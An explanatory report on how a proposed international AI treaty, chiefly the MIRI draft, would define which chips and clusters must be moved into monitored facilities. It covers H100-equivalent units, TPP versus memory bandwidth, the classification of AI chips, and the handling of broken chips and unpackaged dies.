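# Defining which AI chips and clusters must be moved into monitored facilities

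## What chip consolidation is and what a coverage rule must decide

Chip consolidation is a proposed form of arms control meant to help halt or limit the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). States would move the specialised processors that AI depends on into a limited number of declared data centres, where inspectors could check how they are used. This cannot work without a coverage rule, a set of definitions, thresholds and exemptions that determines which hardware must be in a monitored facility and which may stay in offices, laboratories or homes.

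### Chips, training and two measures of computation

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games, but some, such as Google's TPU, were designed for AI. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company NVIDIA that cost about $30,000 in 2025. A cluster is a group of chips networked so that they can work on the same job.

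An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does its task well. Inference, or running the finished model, uses the numbers to answer a question or write a program without changing them. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, but the same chips can do both. Anyone who wants to stop the training of new models while letting people use existing ones therefore has to know what the chips are doing, not just how many there are.

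Computation comes in two measures that are easy to confuse. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic done in total, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip does it, so the two stand to each other as distance does to speed. An H100 can manage 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on coarser 8-bit numbers. Working in 8-bit at half its peak, it gets through roughly 10^15 operations a second. The length of a training run is then:

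time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s achieved per chip)

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one such chip 32 years but a cluster of 100,000 less than three hours. A limit on hardware can therefore enforce a limit on training, because if nobody has more than a few chips outside supervision, a large unsupervised run takes too long to be worth starting.

### Why the proposals want chips in known places

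Data and algorithms matter to AI as much as chips do, but people can copy them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge chips the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects. Chips also come from very few factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

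Those chips are hard to monitor from a distance. A satellite can detect a large data centre and its cooling plant, but not the computation inside, and Harack and colleagues doubt that even hacking and espionage would give one state a reliable, continuous view of everything a rival's data centres compute. Monitoring through the chips themselves is also of limited use for now. Chipmakers could add location tracking through a software update, but an owner can decline the update, and a capable state could probably defeat the tracking. New chips designed with built-in monitoring would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock.

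Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. There may also be a quicker technical route. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install separate monitoring devices, for example in the network equipment around the chips, after as little as several months of focused work. But someone has to install those devices and protect them from tampering, so this route also first requires knowing where the chips are.

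The argument for knowing where chips are is stronger than the argument for moving them. The main reason to consolidate them at fewer sites is that an inspectorate could cover a few hundred sites but probably not tens of thousands. Consolidation is also a minority position. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and only one includes it.

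### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed coverage rule published for chip consolidation. It is a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), referred to here as the MIRI draft. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until there is good reason to think it safe.

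The proposed agreement sorts training runs by total computation. States would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. A run between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead only after the state had reported it, with all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because the parameters of many such models are public and nobody can recall them. These limits would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

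To make the limits checkable, each state would have to find, list and consolidate every "covered chip cluster" within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. A covered chip cluster is roughly any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. The state would submit a register of the chips in those clusters, with their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared site. Factories where inspectors could not do this would have to stop making AI chips.

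In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100, which conflicts with the 120-day duty. The conflict affects little computing power, because most chips are in a few very large sites, but a great many of the individual owners would be in that last group.

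Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body would employ the specialists, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical definitions. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which would act by consensus and could each veto the Technical Body's actions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had an international agency and a 15-member council instead, so descriptions of "the MIRI treaty" sometimes differ. Chip controls are half of the plan, and the other half is a ban on research that would make dangerous AI cheaper to build. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with that ban and takes the draft as its working example.

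No such treaty exists, and no government has proposed this one. Scher and colleagues write that the political will is missing and that their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". Political will had changed little a year later. In October 2026, Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* was still discussing how the United States might get China to accept any deal at all on the pace of AI.

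### What owners would give up

Consolidation would leave most AI chips with their current owners rather than transfer them to a state or world authority. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would stay where they are, with cameras, seals and inspectors added. Their chips would have to leave only if the site could not be secured. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would physically move into a larger facility, and their owners would keep using them over the network, as cloud computing customers do now. The draft has no general rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000. Governments could offer to buy chips or subsidise owners' electricity as an incentive, but owners would not have to sell.

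Owners would lose control over how their chips are used. They could not start a medium-sized training run without permission, or sell, move or scrap a chip without telling anyone. If the technical body decided that it could not verify what a site was doing, the site would have to power its chips down. Legal ownership might mean little to an owner under these restrictions. Scher and colleagues seem aware of this, since they suggest that the United States might have to rely on eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation. Only a state that withdraws from the agreement would have to give up its covered clusters entirely or make them permanently inoperable.

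### The choices inside a coverage rule

Schemes that leave chips where they are also need a coverage rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting new AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. Millions of older chips would lack this processor, so they also propose a census, a registry and random inspections to prevent anyone from secretly building a large cluster of unverified chips. They therefore face the same questions as MIRI: which chips are relevant to AI, what size of cluster should be reported or banned, whether gaming cards should be exempt, and what counts as a data centre. They leave these questions open because the answers depend on the policy's goals and current technology, but they think workable answers exist because US export controls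 already make similar distinctions.

The same need arises in AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary, reports that the plan aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips through audited sites. That target is undefined until someone specifies which chips count toward the total.

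Writing a coverage rule involves many separate choices, even for a case as small as a university laboratory that owns three servers with eight H100s each, all in one building.

- **Unit.** Someone has to choose what to measure. The MIRI draft counts operations per second, converted into H100-equivalents, and adds a second test for memory. The laboratory has 24 units.
- **Item.** An H100 is plainly an AI chip. The gaming card in a doctoral student's desktop computer is harder to place, and so is an ordinary processor that happens to run small models well.
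- **Cluster.** Three servers in one building count as one cluster under the draft, whether or not a cable joins them. If the third stood across town, the answer would turn on how fast the connection was and whether the machines worked together.
- **Size.** The draft's line is "greater than 16", so 24 chips are covered. Two servers, with exactly 16, would not be, though the laboratory could not lawfully split up its existing three to get under the line.
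- **Exemptions.** The laboratory may do nothing but climate research. The draft makes no exception for that at this stage; every supercomputer is covered, and only the manner of inspection may vary from site to site.
- **Revision.** Chips get faster and training methods get cheaper, so somebody needs the power to change the other five answers. In the draft this falls mainly to the technical body, subject to veto.

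Proposals differ widely on these points. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals they examined included a threshold. Among the three that set a hardware threshold, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, starts licensing at 10^17 FLOP/s, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts it at 10^18. In 16-bit arithmetic, those thresholds equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s, compared with MIRI's 16. Our laboratory would fall below both licensing thresholds.

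### Two ways to get it wrong

A coverage rule can include harmless hardware or miss dangerous hardware. Scher and colleagues aim for a threshold high enough that ordinary people do not break the rules, but low enough to prevent dangerous work and make it hard to spread a forbidden training run over many small sets of chips.

A rule that covers too much would annoy hobbyists and scientists, and it would also take up the time of inspectors, who are scarce. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. For data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these have nothing to do with AI, but someone would have to check. The harm from covering too much also depends on what coverage requires. Aarne and Petrie would set a comparatively low threshold for registration,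 because registering is a small burden. Under the MIRI draft, the chips in even a small covered cluster would have to be moved to a monitored facility.

The second error is harder to see, and worse if it happens. Harack and colleagues write that exempting weaker hardware makes an agreement much easier to implement but leaves a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first. Whether that share is tolerable depends on what the agreement is for, and the proposals differ on this. Aarne and Petrie think it is enough to govern the most powerful models of the day. They argue that whoever has the most chips will stay ahead of whoever is hiding a few, and can use that lead to build defences. Scher and colleagues want to keep a certain level of capability from appearing anywhere, even once, and they regard a threshold set too high as far more harmful than one set too low.

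The reassurance in the first view does not apply well to the second. Under a halt, the law-abiding owners of large clusters have also stopped, so no advancing frontier supplies the defences, and a hidden cluster gains on everyone else for as long as it runs. A rule written for a halt therefore has to lean towards covering too much, even though this requires more inspectors and loses goodwill.

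## Measuring chips in H100-equivalents

A limit of 16 H100s is simple to apply to someone who owns only H100s, but most owners have other chips, such as older or newer NVIDIA models, Google's TPUs, or processors from AMD or Huawei, and often a mixture. The rule therefore needs a rate for converting each type of chip into H100-equivalents. This rate matters as much as the limit, because if officials count a chip at half its real usefulness, its owner can keep twice as many.

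### The definition

Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent in two ways, joined by an "or". The first is the speed of one H100 on 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s for short. The second is a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824, a measure that comes from US export controls:

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of this step. Engineers count it as two operations, hence the factor of 2. A "non-sparse", or dense, figure excludes a shortcut that inflates many advertised speeds. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

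An H100 can do 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP is still 2 × 989 × 8 = 15,824.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its dense 16-bit speed divided by 989 TFLOP/s, or its TPP divided by 15,824. The draft also gives 15,824 TFLOP/s as the combined speed of 16 H100s. The two figures match only because the bit length and the number of chips both happen to be 16.

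### Nine chips converted

The table shows the conversion both ways. The TPP column uses whichever number format gives the highest result, as the US export rule does. Speeds for the H100, B200 and Rubin come from NVIDIA, those for the TPU7x from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and those for the MI355X and MI455X from AMD. Figures marked ≈ are less certain because they are commonly reported specifications or, for the B200's memory, a share of a whole server's total.

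| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents by highest TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 |
| NVIDIA H20 (for China) | ≈150 | ≈0.15 | ≈0.15 | ≈96 | ≈4 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 2.3 | ≈180 | ≈8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 288 | 19–22 |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 192 | 7.4 |
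| AMD MI355X (2025) | 2,500 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 288 | 8 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 5,000 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 432 | 23.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | ≈780 | ≈0.8 | ≈0.8 | ≈128 | ≈3.2 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming card) | ≈210 | ≈0.2 | ≈0.4 | ≈32 | ≈1.8 |

Makers often sell data-centre chips in servers of eight. Eight B200s have a dense 16-bit speed of 18,000 TFLOP/s, or 18.2 H100-equivalents, so one standard server exceeds the MIRI draft's threshold. An owner could keep two full H100 servers outside monitored facilities, but only seven B200s, which come to 15.9 H100-equivalents.

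About four Rubin chips reach the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's four-Rubin unit, the NVL4, comes to 16.2 by 16-bit speed. That margin is smaller than the rounding in the datasheet. If Rubin's true speed were 3,950 TFLOP/s rather than the listed 4,000, the unit would come to 15.98 and stay outside the regime. Applying a sharp threshold therefore requires more exact figures than chipmakers usually publish.

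### Where the two definitions part

Both halves of the definition give the same result for the H100, the B200 and Google's TPU7x, but their results differ by a factor of two for the 2026 chips from NVIDIA and AMD because of the number formats.

FP16, FP8 and FP4 are ways of writing a number in 16, 8 or 4 binary digits. Sixteen digits can distinguish about 65,000 values, eight digits 256 and four digits only 16. AI models can work with low precision that would ruin most scientific calculations, and less precise numbers take up less memory. Chips can also multiply them faster, so speeds in different formats are not comparable. As Data Center Dynamics pointed out when Google launched the TPU7x, a machine with 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOP/s) in the 64-bit format of traditional supercomputing is more powerful than one with 100 petaflops in FP8.

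In older chips each halving of the format doubled the speed. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and twice as fast again in FP4. AMD's MI455X follows nearly the same pattern, with 5,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and AMD's figure of 20,100 in FP8. Both companies have put most of the new generation's extra speed into the short formats, and a count based on FP16 leaves it out. (The MI355X is a smaller oddity. It runs 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, which pushes its highest TPP up to 3.8 units. In its other formats it comes to about 2.5.)

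The draft does not say which half applies. It measures a cluster's size by adding up its chips' TPP, which suggests the second, but it does not specify which number format to use when calculating TPP. Two Rubins on one board, a product NVIDIA calls a superchip, would come to 8.1 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and 17.7 by highest TPP. The board would have to be moved to a monitored facility only if highest TPP is used.

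TPP seems to reflect the new chips' training performance better than 16-bit speed does. NVIDIA projects that Rubin servers will need only a quarter as many chips as B200 servers to match their training performance. A Rubin equals 3.9 B200s by TPP, which is close to that projection, but only 1.8 by 16-bit speed. NVIDIA sells the chips, and its projection covers only one type of model, so the real advantage may be smaller. But it would have to be about half what NVIDIA projects to match the 16-bit figure.

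Short formats cause a second difficulty, because the draft counts them differently when it limits training runs. For that limit, it counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw number in the format used, whichever is higher. A 4-bit operation therefore counts in full towards the limit, but TPP gives it only a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit operation. As a result, the time an unmonitored cluster needs to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP depends on the format. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take four years in FP16 and two years in FP8. Scher and colleagues use the two-year figure to justify their cluster threshold. Seven B200s would take one year in FP4.

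If officials counted by 16-bit speed, an owner could keep three Rubins, which could get there in about seven months using FP4. If they counted by TPP, the owner could keep only one, which would need nearly two years. These are minimum times, since parts of a training run may need higher precision than FP4, but NVIDIA already lists a 4-bit speed specifically for training. A rule meant to preserve the two-year delay should explicitly count chips by their highest TPP across all formats.

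### Advertised speed and achieved speed

TPP excludes speedups from sparsity. If half of a model's parameters are zero, and the zeros fall in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them. Chipmakers advertise up to twice the speed on this basis, but models that don't fit the pattern gain nothing. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's FP16 speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA discloses only in a datasheet footnote that the speed without sparsity is half that, so an official who missed the footnote would count each H100 as two H100-equivalents.

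An eight-chip B200 server counts as 18 H100-equivalents by its dense FP16 speed. Using the sparse FP16 figure would give 36, and dividing the largest listed figure, sparse FP4, by the H100's 989 teraflops would give 146. Halving a sparse figure does not always give the dense one. In FP4, the ratio of sparse to dense speed is 1.4 for Rubin and 1.3 for the B300, an upgraded B200. One NVIDIA chart compares Rubin's sparse speed with the B200's dense speed.

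Even a correct dense figure is a peak that no real job sustains. Chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and how long they wait depends on the software and the task. Scher and colleagues assume that an unmonitored cluster would achieve 50 per cent of its peak, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The share achieved can differ widely between makers. The Ascend 910C's peak is about 0.8 H100-equivalents, but the American think tank IFP cites reports that it reaches only about 60 per cent of an H100's performance at inference.

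Peak speed is still the sensible basis for a legal limit. It is a fixed property of the chip and does not depend on how well the owner's software uses it, so nobody can escape the rule by arguing that their machines run badly. A limit based on peak speed also errs towards covering too much, as a rule for a halt should.

### The H20

The more serious objection to the unit concerns memory, as NVIDIA's H20 shows. NVIDIA designed the chip for the Chinese market, to stay under American limits on processing speed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than NVIDIA's H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 (SabrePC, *NVIDIA HGX Solutions*), so by this estimate an H20 is worth about a sixth of an H100. Commonly reported specifications give a slightly lower figure of 0.15. Yet IFP reports that the H20 is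 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference.

This is possible because a language model writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory but does only about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 GB. An H100, which reads memory at 3.35 TB/s, needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the 140 billion operations. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds for the reading and about half a millisecond for the operations. The H20's slower arithmetic therefore makes little difference, and it finishes sooner by roughly as much as its memory is faster.

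The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip answers many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic takes up more of the time. Arithmetic's share is largest in training, where the chip processes thousands of tokens per reading, so the H20 falls far behind.

If the MIRI draft counted only speed, an owner could keep more than 100 H20s without crossing its threshold. For the kind of inference in the example, those chips would do the work of at least 120 H100s. Scher and colleagues partly address this with a separate limit on a cluster's total memory, which would limit the owner to 13 H20s.

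The unit also distorts larger totals. In 2025 IFP objected to a Chinese order for 1.3 million H20s, which it described as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. That comparison holds only for the number of chips. The order was equivalent to about 200,000 H100s by the standard measure, roughly one Colossus, and to more than 1.5 million by inference performance. All three descriptions are accurate, but under a treaty that set national ceilings in H100-equivalents, the order would count as only about 200,000.

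### Whether to count operations first

Scher and colleagues compare chips mainly by operations per second because they consider speed the most relevant difference between chip designs. They recognize that memory matters, but they think that it and other properties count for less overall. Their choice is also practical, because a limit on operations per second determines how long an illegal training run would take, whereas a limit on memory would not.

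For chips designed for general use, counting operations also captures memory fairly well. The H100, B200, Rubin, TPU7x and MI455X all have between 70 and 90 GB of memory per H100-equivalent of 16-bit speed, because a fast chip with too little memory would sit idle. The H20 has about 640 GB, but it is arguably a special case, built only to avoid export limits.

Google's latest chips make that harder to maintain. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models. The 8i has a fifth less peak speed than the 8t, but a third more memory and memory bandwidth. Measured by TPP, the 8i comes to about 2.6 H100-equivalents and the 8t to 3.2, so the 8i ranks lower even though it is the better chip for running models. This trade-off is much milder than the H20's, but Google made it for commercial reasons.

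IFP argues that developers now also use inference to make models. They run existing models to generate training data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference and can take up much of the computation. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they have more computation to reason with, so the same trained model is more capable on more hardware.

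IFP's argument is about export controls, which aim to hold back a rival, and it applies only partly here. The MIRI draft allows people to run existing models, so a hidden cluster that only does that may not break any training limit. But the draft also restricts research towards superintelligence, and a cluster running many copies of a capable model could do such research or generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning. The rule counts an H20 as 0.15 H100-equivalents, but for that kind of work it is worth up to eight times as much.

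IFP suggests two changes to export controls. One is to restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory beside the processor) if the US already controls that grade of memory when it is sold separately. The other is to add memory bandwidth to the measures that decide whether a chip needs a licence. A treaty could adapt the second by dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s, dividing its TPP by the H100's TPP, and counting the chip as the larger of the two results.

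An H20 would then count as 1.2. The counts for the other NVIDIA, Google and AMD data-centre chips in the table would hardly change, while the Ascend would rise from 0.8 to about 1 and an RTX 5090 from 0.4 to a little over 0.5. The correction adds one line to a definition and almost entirely affects the H20, the chip that exposes the problem.

### Other units

A treaty could count something else altogether. Each candidate asks something different of inspectors and leaves makers a different way round it.

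| Unit | How inspectors would check it | How a maker could design around it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count them | Put more silicon into each package |
| 16-bit speed | Datasheet, or a test on the machine | Move speed into 8-bit and 4-bit formats |
| Highest TPP | The same, for every format | Cut arithmetic and keep fast memory |
| Memory size or bandwidth | Identify the memory stacks; trace them from a few suppliers | Use other kinds of memory |
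| Electrical power | Meters; remote sensing at large sites | Make chips more efficient |
| Price | Sales records | Discounts, bundles and resale |

Counting chips works well for checking a shipment of identical parts but badly for comparing different ones, because each maker decides what counts as one chip. A Rubin contains two large pieces of silicon, so a rack of 72 Rubins contains 144. Wccftech reported that this rack was first called the NVL144, and NVIDIA now sells it as the NVL72. NVIDIA lists 12 chips per Rubin if memory is included. Each Google TPU7x chip appears to software as two devices.

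Speed is harder to verify than a count. An inspector cannot see it from outside, and a test shows only the chip's speed that day, which the maker could limit with software and raise later. Makers can also shift speed from one number format to another within a single generation. Between the B200 and the B300, NVIDIA cut a server's speed on 8-bit whole numbers from 72,000 trillion operations per second to 3,000 trillion and raised its dense FP4 speed by half, while its FP16 speed stayed the same. The main advantage of using the highest TPP across all formats, rather than 16-bit speed, is that it removes most of the benefit of such a shift.

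Memory is easier to trace. Scher and colleagues note that large stacks of high-bandwidth memory are among the features that set current AI chips apart, and that two or three companies dominate its production. But a rule that counted only those stacks would give chipmakers a reason to put memory elsewhere. Google has already tripled the memory inside the processor on the TPU 8i, so that more of a conversation's working data can stay there. The ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor can also hold some of this data, but it is slower.

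Power is a useful measure because no owner can do without it, but it only suits large sites. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A fixed power limit also allows more computing as chips improve, and the amount could triple without anyone evading the limit. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubins into 100 megawatts. That is 1.6 H100-equivalents per kilowatt by 16-bit speed, or 3.5 by TPP, compared with about one for a data centre full of H100s.

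Price is the least stable of the six measures, but it reflects what buyers value, which the technical measures miss. The Chinese order valued an H20 at about $12,300, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, which is more than two and a half times the price of an H100. The buyers were evidently paying for memory as well as arithmetic, although part of the premium must be because they could not legally buy anything better. Under a treaty that restricted chip sales everywhere, scarcity would distort every price in the same way.

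None of these alternatives replaces TPP as the legal measure, though power and memory would help inspectors find undeclared chips. Any technical measure a treaty adopts will require data on each chip's specifications. Gupta and Mugazambi's comparison of Google's two new TPUs gives their speed only in FP4, so an official working from it could not apply the 16-bit half of the MIRI definition. The treaty's technical body would need the power to make manufacturers disclose dense speeds in every format, and to test sample chips when it doubted their figures.

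## Deciding which chips count as AI chips

A coverage rule needs a way to decide which chips count as AI chips, as well as a unit for measuring them. TPP can be calculated for any processor that multiplies and adds, including many that nobody wants to inspect. The main chip in a 2023 iPhone Pro comes to about 0.018 H100-equivalents. If it counted as an AI chip, a warehouse with 1,000 of those phones would exceed the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and the owner would have to move the phones to a monitored facility.

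### Purpose, performance and use

A definition of an AI chip can depend on what the maker designed the chip to do, how it performs, or how people sell and use it. The table shows five cases that are hard to classify, with approximate peak speeds based on commonly reported specifications.

| Chip | Designed mainly for AI? | H100-equivalents each | Number needed to reach 16 | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
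| Intel server CPU, 60 cores (2023) | No | ≈0.12 | ≈130 | Data centres |
| Intel Stratix 10 NX (FPGA) | Partly | ≈0.07 | ≈220 | Telecoms, data centres |
| Apple A17 Pro | Partly | ≈0.018 | ≈900 | Phones |
| Tesla driving computer (2019) | Yes | ≈0.07 | ≈220 | Cars |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (wafer-scale) | Yes | ≈16 | 1 | Data centres |

Purpose is the easiest test to apply, because makers advertise what their chips are for, but it classifies chips poorly. Engineers first built GPUs for games, and scientists use the H100 for physics and weather simulations. Tesla built its car computer specifically to run neural networks, but removing it from cars would not serve a treaty's aims. A maker could also evade the test by selling the same chip as a scientific accelerator.

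Performance is harder to fake, but a definition based on performance alone would cover too many chips. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's ordinary software, and some server CPUs now include units for multiplying matrices. An insurance company with 65 two-processor servers of the kind in the table would reach 16 H100-equivalents without doing any AI work. The owner of an FPGA (field-programmable gate array) can reconfigure its logic after buying it, so the chip has no fixed speed, and officials would have to count it at the fastest configuration anyone could load.

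The WSE-3 is a single piece of silicon more than 50 times the area of an H100's processor. Cerebras advertises 125,000 TFLOP/s, equivalent to 126 H100s, but that figure assumes sparsity. The chip has 900,000 cores, each doing eight multiply-adds per cycle at about 1.1 billion cycles a second, which gives a rough dense figure of 15,800 TFLOP/s. That is almost exactly the MIRI draft's threshold. The WSE-3 also keeps its 44 GB of fast memory inside the processor, so a definition that required separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory would miss it.

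A performance test handles repurposed hardware well if it measures the right operation. Bitcoin-mining chips are extremely fast at one cryptographic function but cannot multiply matrices, so their TPP is practically zero. GPUs bought to mine other cryptocurrencies need only new software to run AI models. A purpose test would class both as mining equipment.

A definition based on use would exempt the phones, the cars and the insurer, but an owner can switch a chip from climate research to AI in minutes, so inspectors would have to monitor the chip to find out whether the definition covers it. Aarne and Petrie consider using the intended end use or end user to decide which chips must carry their verification hardware. That could work for selected sites whose owners cooperate, but a halt also has to cover buyers who lie about their intentions. How a maker markets a chip is a more stable guide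 than how its owner uses it, and US export law makes some use of it.

### The MIRI draft's answer

Scher and colleagues define AI chips by both purpose and performance. Their definition covers circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", such as GPUs, TPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), and may include hardware built for other uses that can be effectively repurposed. All AI chips must also be "advanced computer chips", which means they are made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer. That condition excludes little, because GPU makers were already using 28 nanometres in 2012. A note in brackets leaves the exact wording to an annex.

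In their commentary, they admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they try to avoid needing one by assessing the whole cluster. A cluster must be monitored if its chips could be configured to train or run AI models and their combined capacity is above the threshold.

An advantage of adding up capacity is that a maker gains nothing by designing a chip just below some limit, because a slightly slower chip counts for slightly less. But this approach does not exclude the phones or the insurer's servers, because both contain chips that can run AI models, and the draft treats chips in the same place as one cluster. Phones also contain NPUs, which the definition names. If a phone's main memory counted as accelerator memory, about 160 phones with 8 GB each would reach the draft's separate memory limit.

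Scher and colleagues think inspectors in a factory could easily tell AI chips from phone chips by looking for high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiply units. The memory is the better clue because phones now have matrix units too. The definition includes neither feature.

The cluster test also doesn't identify which chips are covered by the many duties that apply to individual chips. A state must give notice before transferring AI chips, have new ones tracked from the factory, and deny them to countries outside the agreement. It should also avoid housing them with unrelated non-AI hardware. The draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so without a definition of "AI chip", Apple's engineers could not tell whether they could legally improve the next phone's NPU.

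### Broken and surplus chips

Under the draft, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned AI chips all count as working chips until the Coalition Technical Body has coordinated certification of their destruction. Someone with 18 H100s, three of which are broken, therefore still has a covered cluster. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell parts without permission.

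If states could remove chips from the register just by declaring them failed, they could write off working chips and install them elsewhere. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test every supposed failure, whereas they need to check a destroyed chip only once. Aarne and Petrie likewise want failed devices with their verification hardware to go to a trusted facility for destruction.

Returning a faulty module to its maker for repair would count as a transfer requiring 14 days' notice and approval, so the paperwork would be considerable. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 9,000 such faults a year, though some of Meta's chips must have recovered after a restart or repair. A treaty could reduce the burden by giving standing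 approval for shipments to named repair centres.

Surplus chips are the greater danger because they still work. Tang and Tran noted in February 2026 that American data centres were already decommissioning H200s, which are as fast as H100s. If a treaty classed retired equipment as scrap, powerful chips would leave monitoring every time a large company upgraded.

As written, the duty is also too broad. It applies to all "AI chips", not only those in covered clusters, so a school with one dead graphics card would need officials to oversee its disposal. An annex could limit the duty to chips on the register and to bulk disposals by recyclers.

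### Unpackaged dies and separate memory

To make an AI chip, a factory prints processors on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and a packaging plant then joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. An H100 uses one processor die and five memory stacks. The parts can't compute anything until they are joined, so a rule based on measured speed would count 10,000 unpackaged H100 dies as zero computing power.

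The MIRI draft would require tracking new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. It also covers the factories that make high-bandwidth memory. It does not specify how to count unfinished parts that already exist. A memory stack does no AI computation, so it seems to fall under "advanced computer chips", which parties may trade among themselves without restriction. A state could then lawfully stockpile memory and dies, leave the agreement, and need only packaging capacity to turn them into a large cluster.

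Counting each processor die as the fastest product that anyone makes from it would close most of this gap. The rule uses the fastest product because makers often sell one design at several speeds. NVIDIA, for example, reportedly makes the H20 from the same type of die as the H100, with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled. Memory stacks need no H100-equivalent value, because inspectors could check the number of stacks against the number of dies. A packaging plant that takes in 10,000 H100 dies and 50,000 stacks should produce 10,000 chips or show inspectors the rejected parts.

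US regulators have faced the same question. In 2024 it emerged that dies TSMC had made for another company had ended up in Huawei's AI processors. In January 2025 the US government added a note to its chip definition (Federal Register, 2025). Under the note, an advanced logic die from an unapproved designer counts as a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. One way to do this is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion and the iPhone chip in the table has 19 billion. Transistor count is a useful substitute for speed because an official can estimate it from a die's area and manufacturing process without switching the chip on.

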